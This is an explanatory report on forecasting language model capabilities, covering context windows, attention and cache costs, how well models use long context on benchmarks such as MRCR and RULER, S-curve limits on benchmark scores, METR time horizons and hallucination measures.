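# Forecasting language model capabilities: context length, reasoning and hallucination

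## What is being forecast, and how?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and research agents. Forecasting their capabilities means estimating what future models will do, how well, and by when. Companies make such forecasts before they pay to train a new model, and governments want them before they write rules. This report covers forecasts of how well models will read long texts, reason, and avoid stating falsehoods.

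### From a question to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, contains a riddle that illustrates most of the mechanisms involved. What is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until it meets a grinder, and sits dry until it drowns?

Before a model processes the riddle, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three-quarters of an English word, so the riddle's 25 words come to roughly 33 tokens. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to be split into several. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four.

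The tokens go into the model's context window, whose size is the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once, as stated by its maker. IBM's *What is a context window?* points out that a chatbot's window usually also holds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user often can't see) and any documents the software has fetched to help with the answer.

The model now computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Those probabilities come from pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Whenever it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks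 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wants AI developers to compare their models by this number and to base shared safety standards partly on it. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

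A model that has only been pretrained might well continue a riddle with another riddle, because pages of riddles list one after another. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, teaches the model to answer instead. It includes imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs judged correct or good. These judgments can come from people's preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

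Given the riddle, a model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", defended the answer line by line (a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee) and complimented the wordplay. The other model in the example was a reasoning model, which is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because they have little to do with being up high or being drowned, and settled on a coffee bean. The intermediate steps are also tokens. OpenAI doesn't show them as answer text but bills for them, and users have to leave room for them in the context window. The computation a model uses to answer, rather than during training, is called test-time compute.

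If the user had sent a photograph of the riddle, a multimodal model could have handled it. Multimodal models process images, audio or video as well as text, and they do so in much the same way. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that its Gemini models receive all input, including images, as tokens.

### Three quantities that are hard to measure

A model's specification sheet lists its context window, but a user with a 600-page contract cares about its effective context length, which is the input length up to which the model still reaches a set accuracy on a given test. A single model can have several effective lengths because some tests are harder than others. For example, finding one odd sentence planted in a long document is easier than combining facts scattered across it. These lengths are measured in tokens, and the amount of text a token covers varies by language. IBM cites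 a 2024 study in which one sentence needed more than seven times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, and OpenAI warns in its current guidance that the relation between words and tokens changes with the language.

Researchers mostly measure reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. The questions may have been in the training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Scores also rise with test-time compute, so a reasoning model's score is specific to the compute budget used in the test.

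The evaluation organisation METR uses a measure with more intuitive units, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizons therefore depend on the estimates of human time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. So METR's figures are better evidence of how fast models improve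 than of how long a task they can manage today.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to an article that doesn't exist. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that are hallucinations, but it depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. It hallucinated on 10% of all the questions, 14% of those it answered, and 25% of those it didn't get right. All three rates are defensible, and a forecast is nearly useless if readers can't tell which one it refers to. Declining to answer is called abstention. Whether a model abstains at the right times depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Hallucinations can also be hard to separate from reasoning errors. One test might count the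 answer "sugar cube" as a reasoning error, while another might count it as a hallucination.

### Three ways to forecast

The simplest method is to plot a measure against time and extend the line. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it on the blog Planned Obsolescence to forecast METR's time horizons. The longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give about 19 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra forecast 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently. A month later the next model in the series had a horizon of around 12 hours, and Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote on the same blog that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

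Forecasters can extend a trend without a theory of why it exists, but their forecasts will be wrong if the pace changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, which a forecast made in January by extending the earlier trend would have missed.

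Forecasters can instead start from a model's inputs: computation, data and size. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, says that for its report *AI in 2030* it projected computing power, electricity and data forward, then asked what performance would follow. Others estimate how inputs relate to performance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a curve to the benchmark accuracy of smaller models to predict that of larger ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also tries a two-step method, which predicts a general capability score from training computation or release date, then uses that score to predict performance on a particular benchmark. Forecasting from inputs is attractive because a company knows its computing budget before it trains the model. But the forecast depends on the fitted relation, often called a scaling law, continuing to hold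 beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

Another method is to ask people for their forecasts. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 forecasters predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the actual best score was 40.7%. People can consider information that a trend curve leaves out, such as a rumour about an unreleased model, but their judgement is hard to audit, since many respondents gave no reasons. In practice, forecasters combine these methods, as Cotra did by applying judgement to a trend to reach the 24-hour figure.

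### Why scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark score can't go below zero or above 100%, and what happens in between follows from how people build tests. A few questions are easy, a few are very hard, and most sit somewhere in the middle. A weak model that improves slightly picks up almost nothing. As its ability passes through the bulk of the questions the score shoots up, and then only the hard stragglers remain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes this with one number for a model's capability, C, one for the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how quickly the benchmark fills up. A standard formula with that shape is

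score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose the slope is 1, and a forecaster sees one model score 50% and its successor 73%, then draws a straight line through the two points.

| Capability above difficulty (C − D) | Score on the S-curve | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 119% |
| 4 | 98% | 142% |

Capability grows by the same amount in every row, but the score gains 23 points in the first step and 3 in the last, while the straight line exceeds the maximum. Forecasters have made this mistake with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found RE-Bench forecasts above the highest average score the tasks seem to allow, about 1.82 on that test's scale. A straight line through two low scores gives a forecast that is too low, because scores then start to rise faster.

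Real curves don't match the formula exactly. The floor is often above zero, because guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and faulty questions can keep the ceiling below 100%. Forecasters who understood S-curves still overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Some expected scores to keep rising steeply to around 90%, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%. The actual score was 80.9%.

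A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then computes e^(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but larger tests were less saturated.

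The number of tests counted as saturated depends heavily on how the index treats test size, though. To stop huge tests from dominating, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the top model scores 81% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 78%, the index is 0.94, which Akhtar and colleagues class as "very high" saturation. Counting all 500 questions lowers it to 0.25, which is "low". They found that fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same category under that change, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely moves. The claim that older and smaller tests saturate sooner is therefore better supported than the claim that half of all tests are saturated.

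Time horizons have no maximum, but they have a similar problem when METR runs short of long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

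One remedy is to combine many tests, so that harder ones can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with about 40 benchmarks. This removes the ceiling, but nobody can interpret the index's units directly. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, the spacing on such a scale comes from the modelling assumptions, so equal steps in the index may not be equal steps in ability.

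A percentage score has to flatten because the test runs out of questions, but this does not mean that AI progress itself must follow an S-curve. Anyone who predicts a plateau in ability needs a separate reason for it, such as a shortage of data or electricity. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in February 2026 and argued that growth would soon slow, while conceding that the data alone could not settle the matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released exceeded the curve's prediction.

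### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a measure and a date, and gives a number or a probability. "Models will soon reason much better" does none of these, so it can't be shown to be wrong. Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon reported by 31 December 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a one-in-five chance of less than 15, and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The spread matters as much as the median because it shows how surprised the forecaster should be by a given result. A probability does the same for yes-or-no questions, but only across a group of them. Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of the year, at about 80% each, so one miss was expected and would not have shown that the probabilities were wrong.

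According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once its models' pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. The loss is a precise number, but outsiders can't measure it because OpenAI does so on its own code. The forecast also has no date for reaching that range, and "transformative" could mean many things.

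A forecast can become hard to settle if the measure it uses changes before the forecast date. The prediction market Manifold tries to plan for this in its question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The question uses whatever official scores Epoch AI reports at year-end, and the person who settles it can adjust them if their meaning has shifted. Forecasts without a numerical measure are harder to settle. Cotra predicted that AI would probably not write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided during the summer that the prediction had failed, and then, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, found the verdict more ambiguous than it had seemed.

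## Will context windows keep growing?

Developers publish the size of their models' context windows, so anyone can check a forecast of it. A forecast for 2026 based on one trend measured in 2025 would have been off by a factor of about 30.

Epoch AI collected the stated windows of 123 models. The data begin in May 2023 with Google's PaLM 2-M, whose 8,000 tokens would hold a long magazine article. The main records after that were:

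| Date | Model | Stated window (tokens) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-M (Google) | 8,000 | – |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version (OpenAI) | 32,000 | 4 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 100,000 | 3 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2,000,000 | 10 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 | 5 |

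Laboratories had tested longer context windows in private. Google already had promising research results at 10 million tokens in February 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Our next-generation model*). According to Epoch AI, Google held that version back because it cost too much to run. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* reports that the startup trained a model with a window of 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels.

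Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows grew by a factor of 30 each year, with a 90% interval from 10 to 50. It took the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date, which assumes that windows grow by the same factor every year.

### Testing the thirty-fold trend

Thirty-fold annual growth from Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens implies a window of 300 million by April 2026 and nearly 3 billion by December. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval implies 100 million by April. The actual record barely moved. In May 2026 the startup Subquadratic launched a model with a 12-million-token window, and daily.dev reported a target of 50 million for the last quarter of the year. But on 2 December Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a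 window of only 4 million. Two other startups only matched Scout's 10 million. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) covered the launch of Protea in July, and Mirendil (2026) reports the same window for Fern, introduced in October. In mid-November EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as "coming soon".

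Scout may be an unfair starting point, since its window was ten times as long as most rivals'. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on sale in April 2025, had windows of 1 million tokens. Thirty-fold growth would have brought that to 30 million a year later, but the leading models have stayed at about 1 million. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives that figure for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's *Long context* lists many Gemini models at "1 million or more". The trend therefore overestimates window length by about thirty-fold from either starting point.

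xAI's context windows have shrunk. Sim, a software tool that tracks models, lists 2 million tokens for Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025. AI Toolbox lists 1 million for Grok 4.20 and 4.3, the older models still on sale, and 500,000 for the three newest general models, released between July and September 2026.

The trend was already fragile when Epoch AI measured it. The record grew about 44-fold a year between PaLM 2-M and Scout, but only 14-fold a year if the count starts with Claude 2, released eight weeks after PaLM 2-M. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Scout, the rate was about 6-fold. Growth had therefore slowed before anyone extrapolated the trend. Epoch AI calculated its interval of 10 to 50 by resampling the same models, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the slope of the past trend but not the chance that the trend will change.

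### Why long inputs are expensive

Longer context windows take more computing resources mainly because of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to each other. In every layer, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token to get relevance scores, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by the scores. This lets the model connect a pronoun on page 40 to a name on page 2.

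An input of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs of tokens to compare, so doubling the input quadruples the work. The *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, gives 8.6 billion comparisons per layer at 128,000 tokens, 549 billion at 1 million and 2.2 trillion at 2 million.

Outside attention, a model's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input, so attention's faster growth matters little for short texts. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) of size 128, each token needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations outside attention, two per parameter. Attention needs 4 × 64 × 128 × 80, or about 2.6 million, for every earlier token. The two are equal at around 53,000 tokens. By the millionth token, attention needs 19 times as many operations as everything else, which helps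 to explain why windows grew easily up to 100,000 tokens or so and with more difficulty after that.

Memory is another constraint. The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because otherwise the model would have to recompute them for every new token it writes. The size of this store, the key-value cache, is easy to work out. Many models let several heads share one set of keys and values, so suppose the 64 heads share 8 sets, and each number takes 2 bytes:

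2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

That is about 0.33 MB per token, which is a few letters of text. A million tokens need 328 GB and ten million need 3.3 TB. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's million-token conversation would fill more than four of them, not counting the memory for the model itself. Willison (2024) quotes Magic's estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, would need 638 H100s per user to store a cache of 100 million tokens. The same formula with that model's 126 layers gives 645, about 1% more.

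### Ways round the cost

The original attention software stored the whole n × n table of scores in memory. A program called FlashAttention removed this obstacle to longer context windows by working through the table in small blocks without ever storing it all, and it gives the same results. It still does every comparison, so the amount of computation remains quadratic.

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. The simplest kind follows a fixed pattern, such as connecting each token only to the few thousand before it. Computation then grows in proportion to length, but a token cannot attend to anything outside the pattern, however relevant. Newer methods choose tokens by their content. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains a small selector that scores earlier tokens, so that full attention processes only the best matches. But the selector still compares every token with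 every other, and Ramirez and colleagues calculate that beyond about 52,000 tokens it takes more computation than the attention that follows.

Subquadratic uses a selector whose computation grows in proportion to input length. At 4 million tokens, Savant does 575 times less attention computation per layer than a standard model while processing the input. The total saving is smaller because the rest of the model needs as much computation as before. Still, the response times fit the expected proportional growth. Savant starts to answer after 10.3 seconds on a million tokens and after 45 seconds on 4 million, which is 4.4 times as long for 4 times the text. Quadratic growth would have made it 16 times as long. Sparse attention doesn't guarantee that the model considers every relevant pair of tokens. It also doesn't shrink the cache by itself, since the selector might need any earlier token.

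Linear attention and the related state-space models replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that they update after each token, so both memory and work per token stay constant. But a fixed-size summary can't hold an ever longer text word for word. These models do well when the gist is enough but are bad at reproducing an exact clause from much earlier.

Many developers therefore build hybrids, in which most layers use the more efficient method and a few use standard attention. This keeps the recall and reduces computation by a constant factor, but computation in the remaining standard layers still grows quadratically with input length. If a quarter of the layers are standard, the same amount of attention computation can handle an input only twice as long. The Chinese developer MiniMax built its M1 model this way, then went back to full attention for M2. According to Ramirez and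 colleagues, the hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but fell behind at larger scale on questions that take several linked steps, and the supporting software was less mature.

Other methods shrink the cache. Sharing keys and values between heads, as in the example above, already makes it eight times smaller. With a separate set of keys and values for each of the 64 heads, a million tokens would need 2.6 TB. DeepSeek's latent attention compresses keys and values further, into a shorter list of numbers. The model loses some detail in what it stores, and it still has to make all the comparisons when it first processes the text.

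A model also needs information about the order of its tokens, which software supplies by encoding positions as numbers. A model trained only on short inputs can produce nonsense when tokens are 500,000 positions apart, because its training included no such distances. Position methods rescale or regroup the distances to keep them within the range covered in training. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes models from Alibaba that reach a million tokens partly in this way, with no extra training for the added length. Skipping that training saves a lot of computation, but the model doesn't learn to use distant positions and distinguishes them less finely.

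The alternative is to train on long inputs, which Alibaba's team also did. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) describes the process for an earlier model. The company took an existing open model, replaced its attention mechanism and lengthened the training inputs in stages, from 262,000 tokens to 2 million. It then trained the model on about a trillion more tokens of books, documents and code. The resulting model could find a single planted fact in 12 million tokens 98% of the time, although none of its training inputs were longer than 2 million tokens. A model's stated window can therefore be several times longer than any input it was trained on.

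Training on long inputs takes a lot of compute, and it can damage performance on short tasks. Subquadratic ran more than a hundred experiments to find a balance. Nous Research's *Lighthouse Attention* speeds up training by using sparse attention for most of it and standard attention for a short final stage. At inputs of 98,000 tokens, this made training 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, and the models did at least as well as ones trained with standard attention throughout. But the models had only 530 million parameters, and when people use a model trained this way, its computation still grows with the square of the input length.

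### Substitutes for a longer window

Customers may not need longer windows if software can choose what goes into a short one. The oldest such method, retrieval, splits a document collection into chunks, finds those most relevant to the question and puts only them into the window. It works on collections far larger than any window and handles daily changes in information well. It fails when the answer depends on how the parts fit together. Ramirez and colleagues describe a contract that defines a term on page 2, qualifies it on page 12, makes an exception on page 46 and amends it in a schedule. A search for the term might return the definition and miss the exception.

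Long conversations and coding sessions need another method, because the material builds up as the work goes on. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. This can repeat indefinitely, but each summary drops details, and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter. A longer window delays compaction, but a long enough task will still fill it. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* presented the million-token window as the end of "lossy summarization" and quoted a customer who had been "debugging in circles" after summaries left out details. Yet Anthropic's current documentation recommends compaction as the main strategy for long conversations and agents, on models with that same window.

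With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a substitute that loses less information. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next. The model can also search earlier windows, so it can look up an old test result even if it never wrote it down. The remaining weakness is that the model has to recognise when there is something to look up.

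Prices encourage these methods. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, and doubles the rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 200,000 tokens costs $2, and one of 900,000 costs $18. Repeated text costs a tenth as much, but that rate also doubles past 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate across the whole million-token window on every current model except its smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5.

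Customers often use much less of the context window than they could. Alex Whedon, chief executive of Subquadratic, told SiliconANGLE that the businesses his startup works with usually stay between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even on models that accept a million (Dotson, 2026). One reason is that accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. Whedon, whose company sells longer windows, adds that these businesses' applications often improve when they supply more input. A recent change at OpenAI gives his claim some support. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default window of GPT-6.1 Sol in its coding and work tools from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens, out of a possible million. *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the aim was to trigger compaction less often, and that OpenAI intends to raise the limit further.

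### Learning on the job

The strongest argument for windows far beyond a million tokens is that they might let models learn on the job. Epoch AI makes this argument in an essay on long contexts. Current models don't keep learning after training, so while a new employee picks up the habits of a workplace over months, a model begins each task with the same fixed connections. But models can already learn from examples in their context window. If the window could hold months of work, including mistakes and their corrections, a model might gain experience without any change to its connections.

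The context window this needs depends on how the software records the work. Epoch AI first assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million tokens last about half an hour, ten million last under six hours, and eight months of continuous recording need 10 billion. Text needs far fewer tokens. Someone who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech uses roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or 36 million a year. By that estimate, Fern's window would hold 100 days of work and the leading models' windows about ten.

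One objection is that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. Epoch AI grants this, and suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise what they have stored, or could keep experience in a trained version of the key-value cache instead of plain text. Employers would also have to record the work, and models would have to use such a long record well. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went badly off course long before their context windows were full.

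Memory is another limit. With the cache from the earlier example, the screenshot version's 10 billion tokens would take up 3.3 petabytes for a single user, equal to the memory of about 41,000 H100s. Standard attention can't handle that, so the screenshot version depends on sparse attention and compression working at a scale far beyond any current product. The text version is much closer to feasible. Its 36 million tokens would need a cache of about 12 TB, or 148 H100s. That is far too much for one office worker, but methods that use less memory could make it practical.

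Research would slow down as well. Epoch AI quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says experiments are easy to repeat when a model answers at once and much harder when it takes three hours. If researchers have to wait weeks during a training run to learn whether a long task succeeded, they can try fewer ideas a year. Brown considers this perhaps the best argument for expecting slow progress.

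### Stopped or paused?

The stated context windows of the leading models have stopped growing for now. Google offered 2 million tokens in May 2024, and two and a half years later the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have about half that. Cost and weak demand explain this better than a technical limit does, since three startups announced windows of 10 million tokens or more in 2026. Large developers have found that a million tokens, combined with compaction, notes and search, is enough for most of the work customers pay for, and that each further doubling would cost more than customers seem willing to pay.

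Both of those conditions could change. Savant suggests that the compute needed can grow almost in proportion to context length, and agents that work for days produce far more text than any person would paste into a chat. But Subquadratic itself cut its window from 12 million tokens to 4 million. Whedon told Dotson that customers needed time to get used to such large windows before the company expanded them again, and better engineering won't fix that lack of demand. MiniMax's return to full attention also shows that a method that saves compute can look fine on standard tests and then fail on harder reasoning.

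Growth is therefore better described as "paused", but its old rate is no longer useful for predicting what happens next. Context windows at the leading companies will probably grow in jumps, when one of them adopts a kind of attention that needs less compute for its main model, and stay flat for long periods in between. The clearest sign of a restart would be Anthropic, Google or OpenAI selling a flagship model with a window well above the 2 million tokens of 2024.

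## How well do models use a long context?

The leading models' context windows stopped growing in 2026, but the models got much better at using them. On one of OpenAI's tests, the score for inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens rose from 36.6% for a model released in March to 96.3% for one released in September. Models improved less on harder tests. A model's effective context length, which is how much it can read accurately, also depends on the test. One model from 2025 managed about 8,000 tokens on one measure and nearly 900,000 on another.

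### From finding a sentence to combining facts

In the easiest kind of test, the tester hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can succeed by matching words. Leading models had near-perfect scores by July 2025, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025).

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) adds near-copies of the needle. The long text is a conversation in which the user makes similar requests several times, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, scattered among many other requests, and then ask the model to repeat the fifth poem. Searching for matching words would find all eight poems, so the model also has to keep track of their order. Developers mostly report the eight-needle version,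 which is the hardest.

NoLiMa removes the words that the question and the needle share. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. About 72% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need such outside knowledge, so a wrong answer can mean that the model missed the needle or didn't know the fact.

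RULER has 13 computer-generated tasks, which *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) sorts into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. In a tracing task, the model follows a chain of references scattered through the text. In an aggregation task, it might have to list the five most frequent words (danjcleary, *Do long context windows actually work?*), so no single passage contains the answer.

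RULER counts a context length as effective if a model scores above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens (LOOM-Scope's *RULER* reproduces the results). GPT-4 scored 81.2% at 128,000 tokens, which is below that threshold. In December 2026 Subquadratic reported 92.6% for its Savant model at 4 million tokens, 31 times the length. But this is an average over 13 tasks, and a model that scored 4% on one task and 100% on the other twelve would get the same average.

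LongBench v2 is closer to real work, with 503 questions on long documents, code repositories, structured data and long dialogues. The best score in *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, was 63.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 53.7% for people. The human score is probably easy to beat, because few people would read several books' worth of text to answer one question. Subquadratic reports 68% for Savant, but this is an average over inputs of 8,000 to 2 million tokens, so it gives little information about performance on the longest ones.

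AA-LCR, a test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, requires reasoning across several documents. In Subquadratic's comparison, Savant scored 84.5%, GPT-6 Luna 84.2%, Sonnet 5.5 82.2%, Haiku 5.5 81.8% and Gemini Hydrogen 72.3%. The top four are within three points, so the test may soon stop distinguishing between good models.

### Effective lengths in 2025

In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each of several dozen models would reach 80% accuracy. It used Fiction.liveBench, a set of questions about long stories, and the two-needle version of MRCR. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew points out that the story questions can't be answered from any single sentence. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found where the line crossed 80%. It then averaged the two lengths. If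 a model had taken only one test, Epoch AI estimated the other length from the usual relation between the two lengths.

| Model (2025) | Stated window (tokens) | 80% length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, April | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1, April | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, May | 200,000 | 2,530 | 1.3% |
| o3, April | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
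| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

Scout, the model with the longest window, fell below 80% after about a page of text. OpenAI's o3, with a window one-fiftieth the size, stayed above 80% for the length of a long novel. Stated window size would have been a very poor predictor of which model would read best.

The individual figures are rough, though. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so Gemini's 877,000 is partly an extrapolation. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same March date got 122,505 and 13,643 tokens, a ninefold difference. The figures also depend heavily on using two needles. With eight, the June version of Gemini scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting.

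Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the best models' 80% lengths and found growth of 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Even the bottom of that interval implies 175 million tokens by June 2026, far more than any model on sale would accept. Effective length can't exceed the context window, so the trend could not continue once it reached that limit. Accuracy at a fixed length, such as a million tokens, is more useful to a forecaster.

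### Does length alone do harm?

Longer tests are often harder because there is more to keep track of. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tried to separate length from difficulty by keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the amount of text around them. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions.

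In every experiment, accuracy fell as the input grew. It fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's, even though the better models could answer the same questions when the text was short.

Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with context length. When they failed, Claude models tended to abstain, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The same weakness can therefore raise one model's hallucination rate and another's abstention rate.

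A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about chat histories averaging 113,000 tokens. Each model answered them once with the full history and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did clearly better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning, answered that a history didn't include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, when it included both. Letting models reason before answering helped, but didn't close the gap.

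Models got worse even at copying as the text got longer. Chroma had models copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. When copying "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro started writing what looks like a web address for a news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County.

Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code, and the study's design supports the conclusion that length alone worsened the performance of mid-2025 models. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study doesn't measure how much length affects current ones.

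### The scores of 2026

The best public series comes from eight-needle MRCR. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the other two when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens | Longest range with at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% | 64,000–128,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% | 256,000–512,000 |
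| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | 256,000–512,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | 512,000–1 million |

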